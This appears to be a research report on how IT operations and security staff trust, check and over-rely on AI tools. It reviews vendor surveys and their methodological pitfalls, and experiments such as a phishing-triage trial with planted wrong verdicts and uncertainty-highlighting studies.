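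Cisco's respondents seem more comfortable with autonomy than Riverbed's. In Cisco's preview, 80% were comfortable with high or full autonomy on production networks, which carry real traffic, but only 24% endorsed full autonomy with no human oversight. Cisco also reports that respondents unanimously set conditions for trusting the AI, one of which was approval gates. This is hard to reconcile with 24% endorsing no oversight. For the other respondents, "high autonomy" with approval gates may be close to what Riverbed's respondents had in mind when they said they hesitated.

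EMA asked people how far their organisation was ready to let its existing AI take automated actions on the network without human involvement, and the answer options separated low-risk operations from the rest. About 48% wanted to do this extensively, 50% wanted it for low-risk operations only, and 2% did not want it at all. This distinction helps make sense of the other surveys. Someone might let AI restart a failed monitoring process at night but not rewrite the routing rules for a data centre, and their answer to a single question about "operational decisions" would reflect only one of those views.

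Several people whom EMA interviewed were wary of letting AI decide on or make changes. The architect at the large retailer would not ask AI to decide on a configuration change, but thought it a good option for checks before and after one. An architect at a media company wanted AI to identify the fault and propose a solution, but was not ready for it to "go loose and fix the problem". A manager at an energy company was evenly split on whether to automate more. Human error had caused all of the company's network outages, which was a reason for more automation. But one outage came from a new firewall rule written in a test environment, and several people had to work together to resolve it.

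The severity of the incident also matters. In Ivanti's survey, 55% of IT professionals said they would never rely on AI without human review for high-severity incidents, and 52% said the same of communicating incidents to executives or other stakeholders. Review matters for these messages because a wrong summary of an outage can lead an executive to promise customers a repair that will not happen. The 45% who did not say "never" for high-severity incidents did not necessarily want AI to handle them alone.

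Ivanti's respondents were more permissive about routine work. About half reported that AI automatically adjusts performance settings (52%) or isolates risky devices (50%), and slightly fewer that it restarts services (47%) or applies patches (46%). Some of these actions could have serious consequences, such as isolating a hospital's medication server.

Most security teams appear to require human approval before AI acts. In a survey by Darktrace, a company that sells AI security software, 70% of security professionals said AI in their SOC could act with human approval. Another 14% said it could take some remedial actions independently, and 13% said it only made recommendations. These figures describe current practice, whereas the Riverbed and Cisco figures are largely about attitudes. If they are accurate, the quality of the approval step matters a great deal, because most of these SOCs rely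 on it to keep wrong suggestions from affecting the live system.

### Worry about over-reliance itself

Rapid7, a security company, commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 500 security professionals about AI in the SOC. In Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 41% were actively worried about over-reliance. Rapid7 describes the concern as teams deferring to AI when an experienced analyst would have caught something the model missed, which is mainly a worry about omission errors.

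Of the same respondents, 97% reported positive outcomes from AI, 98% said it reduces alert fatigue, and 92% said it enhances human analysts and does not replace them. Many must therefore have been both satisfied and worried, perhaps because analysts might stop questioning a tool that relieves them of hundreds of dull alerts. 55% told Omdia that their top expectation of companies providing AI-enabled threat detection and response was visibility into how the AI reaches its decisions.

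The 41% figure shows how common the worry is, not how often over-reliance happens. Analysts in a careful team might worry because they think about the problem a lot, while those in a careless team might not have noticed it. But Thurner and colleagues heard similar concerns in their interviews, so the figure is some evidence that the concern extends beyond the 17 organisations they studied.

### The main figures

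Respondents were reporting on different things. Some described their own trust or experience, and others spoke for their team or organisation.

| Question | Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | McGillicuddy, for EMA | 458 IT professionals who work with network tools | 31% completely trust the AI's insights |
| Trust | Dimensional Research, for Broadcom | 857 people with IT and networking duties | 29% say their operations team completely trusts AI |
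| Trust | Ivanti | The most advanced AI users among 1,500 IT professionals | 49% fully trust outputs that influence IT decisions |
| Judging reliability | Catchpoint | Reliability engineers and managers | 13% are very or extremely confident they can monitor it |
| Errors | McGillicuddy, for EMA | The same 458 | 47% see mistaken insights somewhat or very often |
| Errors | Ivanti | 1,500 IT professionals | 68% have seen a hallucination with potential operational impact |
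| Checking | SolarWinds | 1,048 IT professionals | 71% cite the need to double-check, and 62% difficulty trusting recommendations |
| Checking | Dynatrace | 919 senior leaders | People verify 69% of agents' decisions |
| Human judgement | Pogorelec, on Riverbed's survey | 1,200 business leaders, IT leaders and specialists | 77% say their organisation hesitates to let AI decide without approval |
| Human judgement | Ivanti | 1,500 IT professionals | 55% would never rely on AI without review in high-severity incidents |
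| Human judgement | Cisco | 1,396 people, on network operations | 24% endorse full autonomy with no oversight |
| Human judgement | Darktrace | Security professionals | 14% say AI can take some actions independently |
| Over-reliance | Rapid7 | 500 security professionals | 41% are worried about it |

### Where executives and engineers differ

Executives tend to be more positive than engineers about how well AI works. In the EMA survey, engineers and architects were more likely than middle managers and executives to see the AI make mistakes. Technical staff also complained more often about poor AI quality, which McGillicuddy calls a looming issue that upper management has missed. Executives were among the groups that perceived the most success with AI, and much of the enthusiasm for using it to cut the number of network tools came from them.

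In EMA's survey, 78% of IT executives said AI features were very influential when their organisation chose network products, compared with 59% of all respondents. An executive may therefore choose a product partly for an AI feature whose errors will be more visible to the engineers who use it.

Riverbed's survey had similar results. Pogorelec reports that technical specialists, who deploy and run these systems, favour supervision more than business and IT leaders do. Fewer of them expect autonomous IT to become their company's operating model. They are also less confident in their organisation's governance of AI and rate its data less highly. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) also describes people with technical skills as the most pessimistic.

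The widest gap is the one on readiness mentioned earlier. 47% of top executives considered their teams "extremely prepared" for changing skill requirements, compared with 13% of technical contributors (SolarWinds, 2026). Frontline managers were also more likely than top executives to call formal training the most critical element in building AI skills (61% compared with fewer than four in ten).

Catchpoint found a similar divide over workload. Directors and managers were more likely to say that AI had reduced toil, while individual engineers were more likely to say that toil had stayed the same or increased. Catchpoint suggests that the two groups see different parts of the work. A director gets a clear incident summary within minutes and a shorter meeting, but an engineer had to check that summary against the logs first, and perhaps correct the outage's start time.

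Executives may also misjudge how much AI does without approval. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives believed that AI in their SOC could act independently, compared with 14% of all respondents. The gap is small, and executives might sometimes know about a system that an analyst does not. But an executive who wrongly believes the AI acts alone may not set aside time for staff to review its proposals.

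The samples also lean towards senior staff. Dynatrace surveyed only senior leaders and decision makers, so its 69% reflects what they believe about verification, which may differ from what reviewers do in practice. Directors, managers and executives made up 78% of Dimensional Research's respondents, and middle managers and executives made up 57% of EMA's. If engineers notice more errors than managers do, EMA's 47% would probably have been higher with more engineers in the sample.

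Engineers are sometimes the less cautious group. In the EMA survey, network engineering teams were more open than cybersecurity teams to letting AI act without human involvement, so a person's job seems to matter as well as their rank. In Omdia's research for Rapid7, senior security executives were 1.6 times as likely as operational security managers to be highly concerned about how AI vendors handle their organisation's data. Executives would have to answer to customers and regulators if that data leaked, while the on-call engineer is usually the first to see a wrong diagnosis.

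## What the survey answers can and cannot show

A survey percentage means little unless the reader knows what the question was and what the percentage is a share of. News articles and press releases often leave out one or the other. Four figures from the surveys of IT staff show how much this omission can change the meaning, and how to find the missing information in the sponsor's documents.

### SolarWinds: needing to double-check

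SolarWinds listed "needing to 'double-check' AI outputs" among the areas where AI causes friction, and 71% of respondents reported it. ITPro's *AI is not making IT simpler* stayed close to that finding, saying that the need to double-check adds work. But Nolan (2026), in *More AI, More Complexity*, wrote that 71% "still manually double-check AI outputs", and CIO&Leader's *Your IT Team Is Drowning in AI* said that a large majority need to double-check everything AI produces.

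The survey doesn't show what share of IT staff check AI suggestions, though someone who read only Nolan's article would conclude that seven in ten do and three in ten don't. Some of the 71% who find checking a burden may have stopped doing it. Some of the others may confirm every command in thirty seconds and not think of that as friction. The share who check could therefore be higher or lower than 71%.

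Even direct questions about checking can produce very different answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Those 53 people make up the remaining 5.3%, so the sample was about 1,000 and roughly 1.4% chose "always". The surveys differed in both their participants and their questions.

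The chatbot users were also neutral, on average, about the statement that they don't fact-check unless something seems obviously false. Someone who agrees with that statement can truthfully say they verify "some of the time", but would still accept a plausible command option that does not exist.

### Ivanti: hallucinations that got through

Of the 1,500 IT professionals Ivanti surveyed, 68% (1,020 people) said they had seen a hallucination with potential operational impact. They appear to split into 52% of all respondents (780) who said their team caught the errors in time and 16% (240) who said it did not. Help Net Security treats the 52% as a share of only those who had seen a hallucination, which does not fit Ivanti's other figures. Errors would then have got through for the other 48% of that group, or about 33% of all respondents, which is twice the 16% Ivanti gives.

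Of the respondents who had seen any errors, about 24% (240 of 1,020) said that some got through. Help Net Security reports that these errors reached production (live) systems, but Ivanti's report implies only that they caused issues.

The 24% is a share of people, so it does not show what share of errors teams missed. Suppose 100 people have seen hallucinations, and 76 of them have each seen one, which their team caught. If the other 24 have each seen twenty, and each person's team missed one, then teams missed 24 of 556 errors, or about 4%. If those 24 have each seen only five, and each person's team missed four, then teams missed 96 of 196, or 49%. The survey result would be 24% in both cases.

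Survey answers also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Suppose a tool makes 100 wrong suggestions in a year. The team rejects 40 and accepts 60, then traces 10 of those 60 to the AI after something breaks. It never discovers the other 50, perhaps because they did no visible harm, like a firewall rule that opened one port too many. In a survey, the team would honestly report missing 10 of the 50 errors it knows about, or 20%. But it accepted 60 of the 100 wrong suggestions, so its over-reliance rate is 60%. If it stopped investigating small outages and traced only 2 errors instead of 10, its reported miss rate would fall to about 5%, even though its judgement had not improved.

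### Dynatrace: 69% of decisions and 47% of respondents

Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of AI agents' decisions, yet only 47% of respondents listed human review of outputs among their validation measures. These figures are hard to reconcile, even though the first is a share of decisions and the second is a share of respondents. If the 69% is an average of leaders' estimates for their own organisations, the 53% who did not list human review must have reported that people verify about 42% of decisions on average, even if the other 47% all reported 100%.

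The most likely explanation is that leaders used "verified" loosely. Dynatrace describes people validating decisions through data quality checks, drift reviews, logs and traces, so a leader might count a decision as verified because someone watches a dashboard that would probably show a problem. Giving more weight to organisations whose agents make more decisions could also raise the average.

The 69% is most likely the leaders' estimate of a share of decisions, although one sentence in the same report treats it as a share of respondents. The first reading matches an earlier survey, Dynatrace's *The State of Observability 2025* (2025), in which respondents said humans verify 69% of AI-powered decisions at their organisations.

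The earlier survey covered 842 leaders in six countries in the first half of 2025, and asked about all AI-powered decisions, not only those of agents. Both surveys reported exactly 69%, which may be a coincidence. However, Dynatrace (2026), the announcement of the newer survey, gives a regional breakdown that adds up to 948 people, although the survey had 919. It lists 206 US respondents, while the full report lists 150, and 206 is the number Dynatrace (2025) gave for the earlier survey. Someone may have copied part of the old announcement into the new one. That does not prove anyone copied the 69%, but it is a good reason to ask for the questionnaire before citing the figure as new.

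Dynatrace gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, which depends only on the sample size. For a result near 50%, the margin is about 0.98 divided by the square root of 919, or 0.032. It covers variation from one random sample to another, but not wrong guesses by the leaders surveyed. A vice president responsible for a dozen agents is unlikely to have counted how many of the agents' decisions somebody reviewed.

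Even if the 69% figure is accurate, the over-reliance rate can't be calculated from it alone. Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and people check 69% of both the right and the wrong ones. They check about 35 of the wrong decisions. If they spot the mistake in 60% of those, they stop about 21, and the other 29 take effect. People would catch more mistakes if they checked wrong answers more often than right ones, but participants did not do so significantly more often in the baseline condition of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on decisions made with a language model's help.

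### Ivanti: named owners or policies

Ivanti gives two different definitions of its 85% figure. When it announced the survey, it described the figure as the share of IT professionals with AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place. In the full report, 85% is the share who claim that every AI agent and workflow in their IT organisation has a named, accountable owner.

The full report settles this by giving separate figures for policies and oversight. Of the IT professionals surveyed, 65% had a process for reviewing AI risks, 59% had policies for approving new AI products, 58% had an acceptable-use policy and 49% had an oversight body. Ivanti's executive summary also applies the 85% figure to owners.

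A later infographic, Ivanti's *5 Things Every Leader Needs to Know About AI Accountability*, identifies the owners correctly but reports 85% of IT professionals as 85% of IT organisations. Ivanti surveyed individuals, several of whom may work for the same large employer. The infographic also describes the 68% as people who have witnessed AI produce hallucinations, leaving out the words about operational impact. That description would include people who had only seen a chatbot invent a film title.

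An agent can have an owner without anyone reviewing what it does. Only 42% of Ivanti's respondents said accountability was clear. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman found a wider gap among chief information officers. Its paper *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* reports that 70% require human approval at each step an agent takes, but only 10% could describe on request the core governance information for every agent in production. "Every" is a strict standard, since an officer who could do this for 19 agents out of 20 would fail. Still, asking people to describe a control is a better test than asking whether they have one.

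### Low trust and high reliance

In SolarWinds' survey, 62% of respondents reported difficulty trusting AI's recommendations and 61% reported faster root cause analysis. These figures add up to 123%, so if both are shares of the whole sample, at least 23% of respondents reported both difficulty trusting AI and a benefit from using it.

A survey question about trust measures what someone thinks of a tool, but whether they use its answer also depends on what else is available. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) drew on interviews and think-aloud sessions with students. The students distrusted AI because of its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it more than on human experts, whom they trusted more. The study attributes this to social factors, which favoured the AI. Similarly, a junior engineer might ask a chatbot at three in the morning to avoid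 waking a senior colleague, even if they trust the colleague more.

High trust can also mislead. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

The timing of the question may also matter. Earlier research found that a person's general propensity to trust does not predict their reliance on AI, so *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposed comparing the trust people reported at the end of one decision with whether they switched to the AI's answer on the next. Surveys of IT staff mostly ask about trust in general, months after the relevant decisions.

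### What people misreport about their own work

People can misjudge even work they have just finished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by the research group METR in which developers expected AI to cut their completion times by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut them by 20%, but the trial measured a slowdown. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI now. The developers still misjudged their own working time, and it is surely harder for survey respondents to remember how often they skipped a check last quarter.

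Respondents may also give answers that reflect well on them, a tendency called social desirability bias. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), in which about 95% of participants reported a gain in productivity, warns that this bias and optimism could affect such estimates. Ivanti gives a similar warning about people rating their own efforts or their organisation's abilities. In IT operations, saying that one double-checks AI suggestions, even as a complaint, makes a respondent sound conscientious, so surveys probably overstate checking.

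Chat logs don't depend on memory or pride, as survey answers can, but they are also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that the records show what users say next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. If an engineer reads a suggestion and confirms it against the error log in another window, the chat record looks the same as if the engineer had never checked it.

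### How sponsors choose samples and questions

Dynatrace sells observability software, which shows what is happening inside computer systems. It asked leaders about technical barriers to putting agents into production. The eight specific answers covered rules for when agents may act, visibility, monitoring, troubleshooting, unexpected behaviour, staffing or tooling, tracing effects and linking agents to business results. None was that agents are wrong too often, so a leader with that complaint would have had to pick a similar answer or "Other", which 0% chose. Dynatrace concluded that organisations need observability as a "control plane" for their agents. In a separate question, 55% chose accuracy as a criterion for moving a project into production.

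The choice of respondents matters as much. Dynatrace surveyed leaders involved in or responsible for agentic AI, so anyone whose organisation had tried agents and dropped them was unlikely to take part. Ivanti recruited from survey panels (pools of people available to answer questionnaires) and did not weight the results to match the IT workforce.

Ivanti also compares organisations at different stages of AI use. In organisations where AI is business-critical, 89% of IT professionals said it frequently helps their team detect problems before users notice, compared with 43% in organisations still experimenting with it. But each respondent both rated their organisation's stage and reported the benefit. Optimistic people would tend to rate both highly, which would produce some gap even if AI worked equally well everywhere.

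SolarWinds launched an AI agent, SW1, on the day it published its survey, and presented it as an answer to the problems the survey had found. News in the Channel's *SolarWinds Research* quotes SolarWinds' product chief, Childress, as saying that the right AI tools can reduce the need for manual oversight. An unflattering result such as the 71% can therefore still suit a sponsor that sells a remedy. Results that help sales less deserve more weight, such as Nolan's report that only 27% of SolarWinds' respondents reported a meaningful reduction in alerts and that about 13% said AI had not helped them in their daily work.

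### What surveys are good for

Surveys can ask about the rest of a person's job, while most experiments give each participant one task and no queue of other work. Nolan reports that 44% of SolarWinds' respondents had new or increased responsibility for managing incident response across teams since adopting AI. News in the Channel adds that 48% said AI tools produce too many insights without enough context. A remedy that adds five minutes to each suggestion might work in an experiment but fail in a team with that workload.

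Surveys can also show how views differ between roles. In the same survey, 41% of first-line managers said AI had raised expectations without reducing workload, compared with 18% of top executives. Both groups may exaggerate, but the difference is still useful to an executive planning next year's staffing, because first-line managers are closer to the work.

Surveys can also show how norms vary between settings. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) asked students how they had checked a language model's output on each assignment. When they moved from individual to team assignments, the share reporting no verification rose by 25.2 percentage points, to 32.6%. In the first team project it was 61.4%. Some of the rise could reflect greater honesty, if students find it easier to admit not checking when their whole team did the same. But if students overstated their checking about equally in both settings,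 the difference is still informative. The difference is also consistent with the concern that people in teams leave checking to each other.

### A survey that could estimate over-reliance

To estimate the over-reliance rate, a survey has to ask about particular suggestions. It should draw them at random from the tool's log, because people remember the dramatic ones, and it should reach the engineer who handled each suggestion within a day or two. The engineer's manager should not see individual answers. For each suggestion, the questions would be:

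1. Did you accept this suggestion, change it or reject it?
2. What did you think the cause or the right action was before you saw it?
3. What did you look at before you decided? ("Nothing" should be one of the ordinary answers.)
4. How confident were you at the time that the suggestion was right?
5. Did you expect someone else to check it?
6. Have you since found out whether it was right, and how?

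Someone else then has to check whether each suggestion was right, using the system's logs and the outcome, without knowing what the engineer decided. A questionnaire cannot replace this check, because an engineer who accepted a wrong suggestion usually believed it was right.

Suppose 200 engineers each answer questions about five suggestions, and reviewers judge 120 of the 1,000 suggestions to be wrong. If the engineers had accepted 66 of those 120, the over-reliance rate is 55%. Because only the wrong suggestions count toward this rate, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because one engineer's five answers tend to resemble each other. A more accurate tool would leave even fewer wrong suggestions to measure.

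The engineers' answers would then help to explain the rate. If they described a check for 40 of the 66 accepted errors, the team needs better checks more than it needs reminders to check. If they answered "nothing" for most of the errors, the team could start with the answers about workload and about who else was expected to look.

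## What experiments show when the AI is wrong

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by planting wrong suggestions, but few such experiments have involved IT operations staff. The closest is a Microsoft trial in which security analysts missed far more attacks when an AI agent had labeled them harmless.

### Phishing triage with 167 analysts

Employees report suspected phishing emails, and analysts in a security operations center (SOC) decide which ones are malicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

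Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, without AI. The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and the reasons for it, with the emails flagged as malicious first. The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had sorted them, which let Bono separate the benefit of sorting from the benefit of the verdicts.

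The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono introduced errors by relabelling one malicious email in each queue as harmless and one harmless email as malicious, both with plausible justifications. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. Analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, and spotting a malicious email counted four times as much as clearing a harmless one.

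| Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who judged the email wrongly | Control analysts who judged the same kind of email wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Harmless", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly labelled an attack harmless, 46% of the aware analysts missed it, compared with 17% of analysts working without AI. This difference of 29 percentage points in omission errors is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

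Wrong "malicious" verdicts had a much smaller effect, if any. The over-reliance rate on them was 54%, but 48% of the control group made the same mistake unaided, so most of these errors can't be attributed to the agent. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, which fits with their spending about 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, and with groups this small the true effect could be anywhere from a 13-point reduction in errors to a 25-point increase.

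The aware group took 50.5 minutes over the whole queue and the control group 56.9, which is not a significant difference. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but the figures for individual emails add up only if they are minutes.)

Relying on the agent's "harmless" verdicts also had a large benefit. Analysts without AI wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails. Per queue, the aware group raised about four fewer false alarms and missed 0.29 more attacks, or roughly 14 false alarms avoided for each extra attack missed. That is a good trade-off under the trial's scoring, where an attack is worth four harmless emails, but it might not be for a team that has to rebuild its servers after a break-in.

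In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that, as in Microsoft's product, analysts never open the emails it clears. About 83% of the gain came from skipping those emails. If the agent caught only 80% of attacks, analysts using it this way would find about 70%, compared with 79% for the control group, though that difference was not statistically significant.

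In the trial, 54% of the aware analysts caught the attack that the agent had cleared. Adding those catches would raise the share of attacks found from 70% to about 81%. Having analysts review the cleared emails would therefore have some value, although Bono argues that there is little point because they tend to agree with the agent anyway. The review would take 36 minutes for the 20 cleared emails in each queue, which a SOC could reasonably decide is too long.

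Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and left out 13 analysts who scored below 40%. The analysts in the experiment were using the agent for the first time, in a single sitting. They had not seen months of correct verdicts from it, so over-reliance could be higher in daily work.

### False reassurance and false alarms

Thurner and colleagues asked 25 SOC practitioners to rate five risks of language models: hallucination, bias, over-reliance, data leakage, and loss of accuracy over time. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because practitioners thought it could let a real attack through. These ratings are opinions about risks the researchers chose, but the phishing trial gives them some support.

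A majority of the interviewees also wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The trial offers some support for this, since its analysts seemed to judge the agent's alarms about as critically as they would have judged the emails alone. But they still accepted 54% of the false alarms, and a tool set to raise alarms more readily would produce more false ones.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a field study in a university's security operations center (SOC), found that analysts accepted reassurance from an AI assistant in live work. Two researchers worked there as analysts and built the assistant, which gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the report. Six other analysts used it on 108 tickets. They kept at least part of its text on 91% of the tickets, but its verdict on only 67%.

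According to the published counts, the analysts changed the other 36 verdicts, making 34 less serious and two more serious. They kept the benign verdict on all 38 alerts that the assistant had called benign.

Many of these changes were probably right. Fifteen of the alerts that the assistant had called uncertain and analysts closed as benign were about a tunnelling service. Students often run this service on their own devices, but the assistant had no way of knowing that. However, nobody independently re-investigated the tickets, so the study would have missed any real attack among the 38 "benign" alerts.

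AI models show a similar weakness when they review another tool's work. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program, some of them false. The models missed up to 19 percentage points more of the real flaws when given a false note that a safety check was present. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

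Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. When the notes were falsely reassuring, verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but another model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. A team that adds a second AI to review the first therefore can't count on it to catch a false "all clear".

### IT administrators and on-call engineers

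*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a test that Microsoft ran a year before the phishing trial. The participants were freelancers, about half of whom had at most a year's experience of managing devices. The 181 who completed the test diagnosed failed sign-ins, explained device policies and worked out why devices broke company rules. Those with Copilot scored an average of 6.97 points out of 11, about 35% higher than the 5.18 averaged by those without it, and needed about 30% less time for comparable accuracy.

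The trial reports accuracy by scenario and type of question, but not by whether Copilot's answer was right or wrong. Participants with Copilot still lost over a third of the available points, perhaps by accepting wrong answers, rejecting right ones or misreading the question. Each of these causes would need a different remedy.

Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, report similar benefits from an agent that helps manage the rules for who can sign in to what. Among 162 identity administrators, the agent raised accuracy by 48% and cut time by 43%. These results show that the agent helped on average, but they don't measure how often administrators over-relied on it.

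No trial published in 2026 or earlier appears to have given on-call engineers wrong diagnoses and measured how often they acted on them. The nearest study is *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025), in which eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services used an AI assistant over 17 weeks and 232 incidents. The assistant posted its first assessment within about 36 seconds and later suggested improvements to the team's runbooks, the written steps for handling known problems.

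The study had no control group. It measured how long incidents stayed open and how often engineers updated the runbooks. The average time to resolve an automated alert fell late in the first half of the study and rose again in the second half. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that many outside factors affect resolution time and wish they had measured time to diagnosis.

Two newer papers on root cause analysis tools came closer to measuring over-reliance, but neither did so. *ARGUS* (2026) tested its tool's diagnoses on ten deliberately created faults, then interviewed six on-call engineers about how useful they found it. *KRCA* (2026) describes a system that engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou used in 483 real incidents. Its diagnoses were wrong in 18% of those incidents, or about 87, judged against the engineers' later investigations. The engineers liked the system, according to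 a satisfaction survey. If Kuaishou kept a record of what the engineers did with each wrong diagnosis, it could calculate an over-reliance rate for real incidents.

### Novices, experts and people in a hurry

AI helps beginners far more than experts with reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. The task resembles diagnosing an unfamiliar system. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, one with AI help and one without. The researchers scored each person's written explanation and divided the score by the minutes spent.

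With AI, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level. The experts did not improve significantly. They worked through standard algorithms much faster with AI, but spent far longer on some of the code unique to the program.

The AI also invented security flaws. Three participants reported a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, that did not exist. Each had asked the AI to look for vulnerabilities, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the piece of code the AI pointed to. Proving that a flaw doesn't exist is slow, and an engineer chasing an invented cause during an outage would have the same trouble.

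Overall, though, people misunderstood the programs equally often with and without AI, in ten write-ups each. The AI models dated from 2024, and current ones may well invent fewer flaws. One expert reported having tended to work faster and less carefully with AI, and having sometimes missed important details. That problem may be more likely to persist with newer models.

Beginners may struggle to notice that anything is wrong. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024), 16 people used AI assistants for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. They often followed wrong instructions word for word, and they couldn't tell which of the two assistants was more accurate.

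Experts can still give up a correct answer when an AI's advice is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate. AI help improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice. This figure counts only such reversals, so it isn't comparable with the 46% in the phishing trial.

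The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, a sign of anchoring. They relied on the AI more under a time limit. The time limit did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

### Highlighting uncertain claims

One remedy is to mark the parts of an answer that the AI is least sure of. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) first measured how people behave without such marks. Ninety people chose one car from each pair for a delivery business, using either an AI search tool or ordinary web search. AI users took about half as long and were just as accurate on the first four pairs. On the last pair, where the AI tended to give the wrong cargo space, 47% of AI users chose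 correctly, compared with 93% of people using ordinary search.

Of the 51 AI users, 27 got a wrong answer from the AI, and all 27 followed it, an over-reliance rate of 100%. The other 24 (47%) chose correctly because the AI had given them the right answer, so the 47% overstates how discerning the AI users were. Afterwards, AI users rated their results as reliable as the other group rated theirs.

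In a second experiment, with 120 people, the tool coloured numbers red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. Accuracy on the misleading pair was 26% without colours, 53% with red alone, and 58% when the tool also coloured the more certain numbers green.

The colours worked by prompting people to check further, mostly when the AI was wrong. Among those who saw the colours and had asked the AI to compare the two cars directly, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when its answer was wrong, and 5 of 24 did when it was right. Without colours, only 2 of 19 asked one at all.

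With colours, people made an extra query and took somewhat longer. They also rated the experience slightly lower, at 3.7 to 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.2 without colours, but these rating differences could be due to chance.

The conditions favoured highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first about the last pair, so the red usually marked a real mistake and a second query usually fixed it. Even so, more than four in ten people who saw the colours chose the wrong car. A diagnostic tool that assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis would show no red.

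### Explanations and evidence

Summarizing earlier experiments, Liu and Gao note that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, an engineer can check an explanation in seconds if it quotes the log line showing an expired certificate, but a fluent explanation without such evidence may take as long to check as a diagnosis from scratch.

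Showing people the evidence without the AI's conclusion may be safer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI help on people judging whether statements were true. When people saw only the search results and the evidence the AI had picked out, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 79.3% on statements the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on those it had got wrong. Some other forms helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, and gave no overall gain. The comparison covers only statements on which the AI was relatively unsure, so the results may not hold for confident answers.

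Showing people two possible answers may also avoid some of the harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The model had low confidence on these questions.

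Easy checking matters to SOC analysts too. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used the assistant on just three tickets in more than four weeks while it reported its findings only as text. After the researchers had the software attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up, analysts used it on 105 more tickets in about two months and kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of them. The language model had no means of producing the screenshots, so analysts could use them to catch false statements in its text about a lookup.

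Over-reliance does not necessarily decrease as people use AI more, and an assistant can cite real evidence for a wrong conclusion. In one case, an alert mentioned malware only as background. The assistant looked it up in a malware database, then reported it as though it were on the computer in question. The lookup was real but had no bearing on that computer. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

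### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. Liu and Gao say it reduces over-reliance, citing *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. In that experiment, people in the cognitive forcing conditions accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply saw the AI's advice with an explanation. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a team that adds such a step will probably get complaints.

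Writing down a first diagnosis takes time for every suggestion, including the right ones. If it takes two minutes, an engineer with 200 suggestions, 40 of them wrong, would spend nearly seven hours on it. This works out to ten minutes per wrong suggestion, whether or not the engineer catches the error.

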